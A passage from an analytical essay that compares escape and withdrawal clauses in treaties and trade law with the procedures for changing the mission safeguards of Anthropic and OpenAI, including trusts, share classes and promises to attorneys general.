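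Escape clauses are supposed to permit conduct that would otherwise breach an agreement, but governments often break the rules for using them. According to the WTO, by 2009 no government had managed to justify a safeguard that a trading partner had challenged in a dispute. Another economist, Miranda, objected to Finger and Nogués's favourable account because WTO panels had ruled against many of the Latin American measures. Kuenzel reports that almost 30 percent of all issues raised in WTO disputes between 1995 and 2024 involved antidumping duties, safeguards or duties against foreign subsidies.

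Disputes are a biased sample, since governments presumably challenge the measures they expect to defeat. But unused room below tariff caps biases the record in the other direction. A government that raises a tariff but keeps it below its cap has complied, however much trade it stops, so its partners have no case to bring. Poorer and smaller WTO members take part in far fewer disputes than rich ones. Kuenzel suggests this is partly because their weaker commitments usually leave them more room below their caps, so they have less need for the exceptions that provoke litigation.

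## What states do with exit and emergency clauses

A government that withdraws from a treaty takes back its whole promise, not just the small part that a trade exception covers. If lawful exits invite abuse, the abuse should therefore be clearest in the record of withdrawals. Governments accept that risk because a withdrawal clause insures them against a treaty that turns out badly. Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 such agreements registered with the United Nations, or 3.5 percent. The rate of withdrawal held steady or fell slightly over fifty years, even allowing for the many new states and ratifications.

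Many of these departures were not retreats from international commitments. For example, a member of the International Labour Organization that ratifies a revised convention often leaves the old one automatically. Other states left under pressure. In the mid-2000s, the European Union told countries seeking membership to give up their investment treaties with the United States, though it later softened the demand.

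Exit comes closest to abuse when a state leaves after a treaty's obligations have become stricter. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean states left human rights treaties and the jurisdiction of human rights bodies after new interpretations had in effect abolished the death penalty there. A critic would see governments dropping a promise as soon as it became burdensome. The governments could answer that they had never promised abolition, and that exit clauses were meant for surprises like this.

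### Leaving international organisations

Exits from international organisations attract more attention because these bodies have staff, budgets and votes. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses a search of news archives to count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The number has not risen, although there are now many more organisations.

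Withdrawal has been described as a last attempt to force change after votes, money and diplomacy have failed. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have drifted away from those of other members, or when they are losing power and expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Populism and nationalism are not consistent causes. States leave organisations with tough enforcement no more often than they leave other organisations. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to combine an exit with strict rules, but states that dislike enforcement may never have joined those organisations.

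Threats to withdraw are much more common than withdrawals. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 percent of them. In 2018, for instance, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. Governments may carry out threats to leave regional organisations more often. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 such threats and over 50 exits since 1945, although some governments may have left without threatening first.

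About half of the states that withdraw later return to the same organisation. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and was back by 1977. Leaving does the state some damage. *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2025 book, reports that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade states that leave and that these states win fewer temporary seats on the UN Security Council. The organisation usually survives. In their 2024 article *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals and the death of organisations are linked in general, though they have found that the exit of founding members raises the risk.

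These statistics stop in 2022, before the largest announcement of withdrawals by any one country. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations, in a memorandum that the Federal Register printed as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). This total is not comparable with the 387 earlier withdrawals, because the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them on the list. Some of the other bodies have no member states, such as the United Nations University, which published their analysis. The list leaves out the World Bank and the United Nations as a whole, where the United States has unusual power.

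The United States has also left the World Health Organization, and its departure from UNESCO takes effect on 31 December 2026. In September it left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025 and left exactly a year later, the date given in the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025). No other country has quit the agreement twice, Schonhardt notes in *So long, Paris* (2026). In February 2026 the United States also gave notice that it would leave the parent treaty, the UN climate convention. It remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

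The withdrawals in this record all followed the rules. Both climate treaties require only written notice, which the United States gave, and a year's wait. The long historical record suggests that most states rarely withdraw, but that pattern offers little protection against one government that decides to withdraw often.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

A derogation is a smaller step than withdrawal, but governments take it just when their citizens most need protection. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) counts 586 derogations by 33 states, based on notices filed under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human rights conventions. By the end of 2008, 164 states had joined the Covenant alone, so most members had never filed a notice.

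The treaties' drafters distrusted national courts and parliaments in a crisis, so they relied on international supervision. Under the Covenant, a government must tell the UN which rights it is suspending, why, and when it will stop. But other governments have rarely challenged a derogation, and only in Europe. International tribunals usually accept a government's word that an emergency exists, although they often find that the government's measures went too far.

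Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue instead that the notices matter because people at home can use them. Suppose a government facing riots announces that it will restrict public assembly in one region for twelve months. The formal notice makes the emergency more believable, so judges and voters are more willing to wait. It also gives them a standard for judging the government, and opponents can cite it if the police break up meetings in another region or the restrictions continue into a second year.

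A government that doesn't fear judges or voters gains little from this bargain. As the theory predicts, stable democracies and countries whose courts can check the executive were the most likely to derogate and to state which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments without those checks often violated rights without filing anything. When they did derogate, they generally gave no such information and kept derogating year after year.

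Repeated use is common, and only nine of the 33 states had a derogation in force in just one year. Another nine, including Britain, Peru, Algeria, Israel and Colombia, account for about 65 percent of all the years that states had one in force. Peru filed 264 notices, many of them around the time President Fujimori suspended the constitution and shut down Congress in 1992. Long use is not always abuse, since Hafner-Burton and colleagues find that stable democracies with strong courts also derogate for long periods, but only when they face extreme political violence.

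Their data can't show that filing a notice makes a government behave better, because courts and voters may restrain the same governments whether or not they file. *Pandemic Pass?* also reports that derogations during the COVID-19 pandemic did not match the earlier finding about democracies. Guatemala filed 18 and Peru filed 17.

The study still gives reason not to judge an emergency clause by how rarely governments use it. A government may leave the clause unused because it respects rights, or because nobody can hold it accountable for violating them. Neumayer found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including rights that the treaties say no government may suspend. Helfer concludes that derogation clauses seem to have the least effect where they are most needed.

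### Restraint when everyone is in trouble

In trade, governments have shown restraint without any court ordering it. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, asked members in 2009 for "restraint in exercising WTO rights". A worldwide recession gives every government both a political motive to protect its industries and the evidence of injury it needs to do so lawfully, yet governments had opened fewer new investigations in 2008 than in 1999 or 2001.

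Davis and Pelc (2017), in *Cooperation in Hard Times*, examined why. They studied 29 economies from 1996 to 2011, counting the European Union as one, and recorded whether each government opened an antidumping, anti-subsidy or safeguard investigation on each product. They scored each country from 0 to 6, with one point for each kind of crisis, such as a currency collapse or a debt default. They then compared governments in crisis alone with governments whose trading partners were also in crisis.

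A severe crisis at home with none abroad raised the chance of an investigation by about ten percentage points. When the crisis was severe both at home and abroad, the chance was about two points lower than with no crisis. The comparison controls for changes in imports and exchange rates, so falling trade doesn't explain the difference. Davis and Pelc found the same pattern for ordinary tariff increases below the cap and in the years before the 2008 crisis.

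Their explanation is fear of retaliation. When partners are also under pressure, one new tariff is more likely to provoke others, and a country in recession is hurt most by losing its export markets. International organisations helped by publishing what each government was doing, and politicians kept recalling the Smoot–Hawley tariff of 1930, which set off a round of retaliation. Sympathy for partners is a poor explanation, because governments whose own economies were doing well opened more investigations when others were in crisis. They probably did so because struggling foreign firms were selling off their surplus cheaply.

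Davis and Pelc admit that they can't observe the coordination directly. Banking crises also didn't fit the pattern, since governments opened more investigations when these crises were widespread. Still, this is the best evidence that states can refrain from using a lawful escape when they are tempted to, and that restraint depends on partners who would notice and retaliate.

### Leaving the nuclear treaty

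The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. The clause is self-judging, meaning the state using it decides whether it has met the conditions. Helfer notes that arms control treaties generally work this way.

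North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It cited American military exercises with South Korea and accused the agency of bias. The Security Council urged it to reconsider, the United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. An agreement in 1994 froze its production of plutonium for about eight years.

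That agreement collapsed in late 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Security Council took no action at the time. In 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear device, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea lawfully left.

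While North Korea was still a member of the treaty, inspectors found signs that it was hiding plutonium, so the exit clause probably didn't cause it to seek the bomb. But the clause made no provision for a state that breaks the treaty and then leaves to avoid the consequences. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. This closes part of the gap in principle, but any penalty still depends on the Council, where any permanent member can veto it.

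### Leaving the landmine treaty

A state that withdraws from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines must give six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons. If it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters included this rule because they wanted the ban to hold in war, when armies most want mines.

No state left the convention until 2025. In March of that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because of the threat from Russia, which has never joined. Finland followed in April. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect by the end of December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five states were at peace, gave their reasons and completed the notice period. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

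Ukraine could not leave in this way. President Zelensky approved a withdrawal in June 2025, but under the convention, a withdrawal by a state at war doesn't take effect until the fighting ends. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, so any case for it must rest on general treaty law, which sometimes excuses a state when circumstances have fundamentally changed. Several members objected, and they have the stronger legal argument, because that rule covers changes the parties didn't foresee, and the convention's drafters included a clause about war. The moral question is harder, because Ukraine was defending itself against an invader that was using mines freely.

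### The security exception in trade

Article XXI of GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Unlike an exit clause, it has no notice period, and unlike the safeguard rules, it requires no proof of injury and no compensation.

For decades, governments seldom relied on GATT's security exception. Sweden tested its limits in 1975 by restricting shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden dropped most of the restrictions in 1977. One plausible reason for governments' restraint is that stretching the exception would have encouraged their partners to do the same.

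No panel interpreted the exception until 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel ruled that it could review Russia's decision, although Russia, supported by the United States, argued that it had no such power. It held that a government may largely judge for itself what its security requires, but that a panel can decide whether there is a war or emergency. The government must also act in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won under this test because there was plainly an emergency in its relations with Ukraine.

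In 2020 a second panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency that could justify measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate television service that was copying the broadcaster's programmes.

The important test was the American tariffs of 2018, 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, which applied to imports from allies as well as rivals. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, finding that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges because the United States had blocked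 their appointment. A ruling under appeal has no legal force, so the cases stopped. In 2025 the United States raised both tariffs to 50 percent for most countries.

China, Turkey and other countries had imposed counter-tariffs, arguing that the American measures were really safeguards, which would have entitled them to retaliate. In 2023 panels rejected this argument because the United States had claimed the security exception instead. By choosing the less demanding label, the United States avoided both the duty to compensate and, at least in law, the usual retaliation.

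### Why some ways out stay closed

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Landmine convention | GATT security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months | Six months | None before acting |
| Reasons | Statement of the extraordinary events | Full explanation | None required in the text |
| Who judges | The state that leaves | Nobody, as there is no condition beyond notice and peace | The state judges necessity; a panel can judge the emergency, but the loser can block its ruling |
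| In war or crisis | Available | Barred until the conflict ends | Available, and a crisis is one of the grounds |
| Contested use | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | Ukraine, 2025 | United States, from 2018 |

The notice period helped in 1993 because other governments had something to offer North Korea and three months to offer it. In 2003 only one day of the period remained, because North Korea had in effect used the same period for both withdrawals. A drafter could prevent this by making the period restart whenever a party renews its notice.

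A longer delay can also outlast the leader who wants to leave. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would quit the Paris Agreement, but the agreement barred members from giving notice for three years after it took effect and then required another year's wait. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election, and his successor rejoined within months. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three years had passed, so he had to wait only one year and would still have three left in his term. Helfer cites research by Koremenos and Nau which suggests that drafters tend to set longer waiting periods in treaties meant to bind a government's own future conduct, which is also the purpose of a mission lock.

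Having to give reasons did little by itself to restrain states. North Korea and the five European states all gave reasons, and nobody could reject them. The human rights notices worked better because a judge or voter could compare them with what the government did next. Likewise, a duty to explain its exceptions would not much restrain a company that judges them itself, unless someone with power over the company reads the explanations.

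An outside judge is the most obvious remedy for a self-judging clause, but the steel cases show that the judge must be able to keep working after ruling against a government. The panels read the exception carefully and left governments a great deal of room. They still failed to restrain the United States, which could disable the WTO's court of appeal without leaving the organization or amending its rules. Smaller countries with less power over the WTO might have complied.

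Barring exit when temptation is greatest has a different weakness, because parties that see the moment coming can leave beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mines would be worth 50 to a country in a war, and that leaving the convention would lose it goodwill worth 3 a year. If it could leave once war began, it would stay in until then. If exit is barred during war, it has to decide in advance. At a 1 percent annual chance of war, having mines available is worth only 0.5 a year, so it stays. At 10 percent, having them available is worth 5 a year, so it leaves, although no war comes in nine years out of ten.

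The bar on withdrawing during a war therefore binds countries that feel safe or don't see the war coming, and it gives countries that fear a war a reason to withdraw before it starts. A company's founders would face the same problem if they barred changes to a mission lock only during a takeover bid or a cash shortage. Shareholders who expected either would vote to change the lock beforehand, unless the ordinary process for changing it took longer than the warning they had.

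## Who can change the mission controls at Anthropic and OpenAI

The procedure for amending a company's mission lock determines how quickly its owners can loosen it and whose help they need. At Anthropic, the people who vote on amendments run, own or oversee the company. OpenAI has also made promises about its governance to two state attorneys general, who have no stake in the company.

Both companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law provides the default procedure for changing a charter. The directors propose an amendment, then holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. Shareholders who want a change that the directors oppose must first replace the directors, so whoever chooses the directors can usually block an amendment. A company can add stricter requirements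 to its charter. It can also put some controls in private contracts, which follow their own rules.

### Anthropic's original three routes

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees could elect only one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust or its rights.

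| Who must agree | When | Who can block the change |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees and shareholders | At any time | Either group |
| Trustees and directors | Only until the trustees could elect most of the board | Either group |
| A supermajority of shareholders | At any time, with a threshold that rises over the years | A large enough minority of shareholders, but not the trustees |

The same routes applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. This was careful drafting, because governments that want to escape a trade promise tend to pick the easiest exception, and shareholders who wanted to weaken the trust would presumably look for the easiest document to amend.

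The second route closed once the trustees could elect most of the board, probably because by then they could have chosen directors who would approve whatever they proposed. The first route needs the trustees' consent, so only the third threatens them. Morley and colleagues gave no percentages for the third route.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety commitments of AI companies, objected in 2024 that the trust might be powerless because shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and nothing public showed that the trustees could act against most shareholders' wishes. Stein-Perlman then obtained the charter from Delaware's public records and reported that holders of 75 percent of the voting shares could approve a change to the trust's rights. This threshold was to rise to 85 percent a year after the trust reached its full power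 over the board. The charter also allowed a change if the founders and certain groups of investors each approved it in separate votes.

These figures resolve part of the objection. Shareholders needed slightly more than 25 percent of the votes to protect the trust at the 75 percent threshold, and slightly more than 15 percent at the 85 percent threshold. A group of founders and employees with a fifth of the votes could therefore have blocked everyone else only at the higher threshold. But outsiders couldn't see how many votes each group held, or whether the trust agreement contained an easier way to change the trust, so they still had little way to check how well protected it was.

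An earlier version of the charter also prevented a bare majority of the board from making some decisions on its own. According to loops, matters listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy. On the five-member board planned in 2023, the trust's three directors would have made up only 60 percent, so they would have needed a fourth vote to decide any of those matters against the investors' director. By October 2026, the charter no longer contained the clause.

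Shareholders may also be able to restrain the trustees in court. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, so the shareholders who may enforce the trust could sue trustees they believed had ignored profit, though a court might side with the trustees. The public apparently has no matching right to sue over the mission.

### The shares after the listing

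When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had a board of seven and new voting rights. It had five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
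| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

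The largest outside investors have almost no formal say. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, both as Class N shares. These shares generally become voting Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

Suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Anthropic's existing commitments require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing, and some suppliers can withhold financing if the company misses agreed conditions. With such rights, an investor without a vote could still make a costly safeguard harder to keep, though Zinner notes that having them doesn't show that a supplier has used them to press the company.

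However many shares Anthropic sells to the public, the founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote. A majority of the continuing founders decides how to cast that share. If they can't agree, it generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If 60 percent of Class A votes favour a proposal but four of the seven founders oppose it, the proposal receives only about 30 percent of the general vote and fails. It would fail even if every Class A shareholder supported it. But if the founders are deadlocked, their share also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

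The founders gained this power through an amendment. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that, before the listing, the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special class of shares. Anthropic's reason was that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The amendment protects the mission from impatient investors for as long as the founders remain committed to it, but not from the founders themselves, who run the company and face the same competition as any other executives.

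The new class also lets the founders, if united, block any vote of general shareholders, since everyone else together has 49.9 percent. Investors could once have used a supermajority vote against the founders, but they would now need support from some of them. If the old 85 percent threshold applied to the new general vote, the founders would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes to reach it. At 75 percent, they would need about half.

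### How the trust could lose its powers

In the charter that applied in early October 2026, just before the listing, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. The company could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes. loops therefore inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, and presumed that a large majority of shareholders could use it.

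The trust agreement and a related voting agreement were not public at that time. The trust is apparently a party to the voting agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in a certain way. loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought it might do so as part of the listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) counts 33 exhibits with the company's first filing, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement is among them. The charter alone doesn't show how secure the trust is, because a private agreement with a lower threshold would make the charter's supermajorities irrelevant.

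Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears. According to KSL, Anthropic explains such plans in its filing as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share instead passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

Anthropic's public benefit purpose is a weak substitute for the trust. Whoever took over the trust's power to choose directors could pick people who interpret the purpose loosely, and the company can amend the purpose, which is in its charter. Under Delaware law, an ordinary majority of shareholders can now approve giving up public benefit status. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold, the founders could supply that majority by themselves once the board had proposed the change. The trust's directors could block the proposal only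 if they were still a majority of the board and voted together.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that they can do so if the employees support them. The 2023 failsafe required investors who wanted to weaken the trust to win over almost everyone else with a vote, whereas this route would require agreement only between the founders and employees, who work together.

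Whether that is easier depends on the employees. Many joined because of the mission, and they are more likely than investors to understand what a safeguard does. But many also own shares, and their managers can affect their careers. OpenAI's experience suggests that employees may not side with a mission guardian. The company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Stokel-Walker recounts that he returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors.

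### Who controls the seventh seat

One procedure lets Anthropic's employees vote on a single board seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust nominates someone to this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. Mowshowitz's claim that founders and employees can overrule the trust is broader than this, since the trust fills its other three seats without such a check, although the designated seat can decide who controls the board.

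Suppose Anthropic's executives want to drop an expensive safeguard. The three directors elected by the founders and the designated director support them, and three of the trust's directors oppose them, so the board would vote four to three to drop it. The trustees want to replace the designated director before the vote. Doing so takes up to three steps.

1. The trustees vote. When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, four of the five trustee positions were occupied, so three trustees would have to agree. Two could block the attempt.
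2. The nominating committee approves the removal or refuses it. If it approves, the director leaves.
3. If the committee refuses, the employees decide. If they support the trustees, the director leaves. Otherwise the director stays and the safeguard falls.

The trustees must then fill the seat, and the committee can send that choice to the employees too. Public investors have no vote at any stage. The founders have no formal vote either, but one of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", and this exemption has let Amodei help check the trust.

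The trust controls three seats alone, and the founders have three. The trust gets the seventh only if the committee or the employees agree. The trust's majority is real, because the trustees choose first and can often expect approval. But it is weaker than the usual description of the trust suggests, because in a dispute it depends on other people's approval.

It is unclear whether this condition was new in 2026. In describing the earlier charter, loops lists four directors elected by the trust and mentions no such check, but the confidential voting agreement may have contained one. If the condition was new, the trust lost some power over the board even though it still fills the same number of seats.

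The trust can also lose its majority if it is slow to fill a vacant seat. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive would break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. During those months, the founders' side could have won a tied vote without amending anything.

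The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they may renew without limit. In October the trust's chair was Neil Shah, a global health expert. The other trustees were former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security specialist Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. That matters because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so the trustees have to judge which directors will understand a dangerous model well enough to stop it.

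The balance of power will shift again when most of the founders have left and their special share has ended. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms. If one group is elected each year and the trust has also ended, someone who bought most of the voting shares would usually need two annual elections to replace most of the directors. If the trust still exists, it will still have the most influence over the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company.

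### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

Investors would find it harder to remove OpenAI's guardian, the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. To end this power, investors would ordinarily need the directors to propose an amendment. The foundation could replace any director who tried, so investors would need its cooperation.

The foundation might have reasons to cooperate. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 percent of the company, so it gains when the company's value rises. It can spend those gains on charitable work, which gives even a sincere foundation a reason to tolerate a profitable risk. Nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable financial interest.

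The attorneys general are most useful when the guardian and the investors both want a change, because they can still object to it. They had influence over OpenAI's reorganisation because the company began as a charity, and an attorney general supervises charities and can sue one that diverts its assets to other purposes. OpenAI had to satisfy Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

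The terms that Jennings announced included these:

- The foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave investors' returns out of account.
- A safety committee remains part of the foundation and can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.
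- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors would not serve on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

The second term is stricter than ordinary public benefit status, under which directors must balance the mission against profit. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a competitor was gaining customers would be considering a factor the term excludes.

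Advance notice gives the attorney general time to ask questions, negotiate or go to court, but not a veto. The three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly gave other governments time to bargain with North Korea in 1993. But OpenAI made its promises to public officials, so a vote of its directors or shareholders shouldn't be enough to cancel them. The company would have to persuade the officials to accept new terms or risk a lawsuit.

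It is less certain how a court would treat a broken promise. Bonta's memorandum has two signatories and looks more like a contract than Jennings's statement. Jennings or a successor might have to rely on general charity law and show that a particular change to the company's governance harmed the foundation's charitable purpose. That could be difficult if the foundation agreed to the change and received a good price for it.

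An attorney general also has aims other than safety. Bonta obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, which is good for the state but has little to do with safe AI. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor may care less about the agreement. A gradual decline in oversight is especially easy to miss. If the safety committee stopped objecting to releases, OpenAI would have nothing to report because its governance wouldn't have changed.

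### Price, proof, notice and an outside judge

The trade models discussed earlier suggest that an escape clause should require the party using it to give something up or prove need, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms do little to require either.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a change | No known payment, though founders may need employees' support | No known payment, though breaking a promise to an attorney general risks a lawsuit |
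| Proof of need | Votes are enough under the three routes of 2023 | No fixed test, though an attorney general can ask for reasons |
| Advance notice | Trustees, for certain major actions | Delaware's attorney general, for significant changes in governance |
| Who can go to court | The company and qualifying shareholders | Attorneys general and qualifying shareholders |

A penalty for the person seeking the change would discourage casual use. At Anthropic, the nearest thing to one is the embarrassment of losing an employee vote, or of winning it and then having opponents resign. This may be a serious deterrent while skilled researchers are scarce. This deterrent would weaken if AI systems took over more of the researchers' work, which is also when the models would be most powerful.

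Proof is harder to require because the two companies' missions are so broad. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. To use the WTO's escape clause, a government must at least show that an industry has lost sales, but a company's board can defend releasing a risky model by arguing that humanity will benefit from having it sooner, which is hard to disprove.

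The broad purpose still has some use. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. It was so far above the company's estimated value that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought Musk would treat users unfairly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. The purpose permits them to refuse such an offer, though it is less clear that it requires them to.

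Anthropic has had to give more people notice of major changes since its listing. The trustees already had a right to advance notice of certain actions, which according to loops include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. As a public company, Anthropic must now also inform investors before a shareholder vote and publish amendments to its charter. Journalists and employees can read these documents too, so the founders could no longer amend the charter without outsiders noticing.

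Delaware law lets some shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue if directors fail to balance profit with the public interest. They must together own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, that is about 22,500 shares. A charity or a group of concerned employees could afford this, so the rule is more open than the one for enforcing the trust. But directors have wide discretion over the balance, and someone injured by a model can't sue this way without owning enough shares.

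OpenAI has the stronger outside check, mainly because the company can't remove it. At Anthropic, it is up to the trustees to defend the mission against a change to their own powers. If they consent to the change, the remaining votes belong to people with a financial interest in the company. At OpenAI, an attorney general can sue even if the foundation consents.

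## What happened when mission guardians could not be removed

Investors can't dismiss the foundation that controls OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders end its trust. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn that OpenAI's arrangement may not make its mission safer. They argue that guardians who have no reason to fear investors can go too far and provoke a reaction that defeats their own purpose. Their evidence comes from OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the only two companies they know of that combined such guardians with investors whose profits the mission might threaten.

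### Why removable guardians might last longer

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward them for pursuing it well. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended.

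Their remedy is a shareholder vote like Anthropic's, which they call a "kill switch". They expect investors to use it rarely. Guardians who can be removed will drop plans that most investors strongly oppose, and investors will hesitate to remove guardians who are plainly protecting the public, since that would invite criticism or government intervention. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that such guardians can push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

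This is Rosendorff and Milner's argument for escape clauses applied to company law. An owner that can't tolerate the guardians' decisions looks for a way around a rigid mission lock, much as a government under heavy pressure breaks a rigid trade agreement. In both cases, an escape clause is meant to keep the dispute within the rules.

The kill switch works more like an exit clause than an escape clause, because investors who use it don't have to pay anything and the guardians don't come back. It can preserve a mission lock only if the threat of using it is enough that investors never have to.

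### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

In 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics. To win the deal, Unilever accepted a board on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove independent directors only if a majority of them asked it to in writing, according to the merger agreement quoted in a court filing published by Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the brand's charity.

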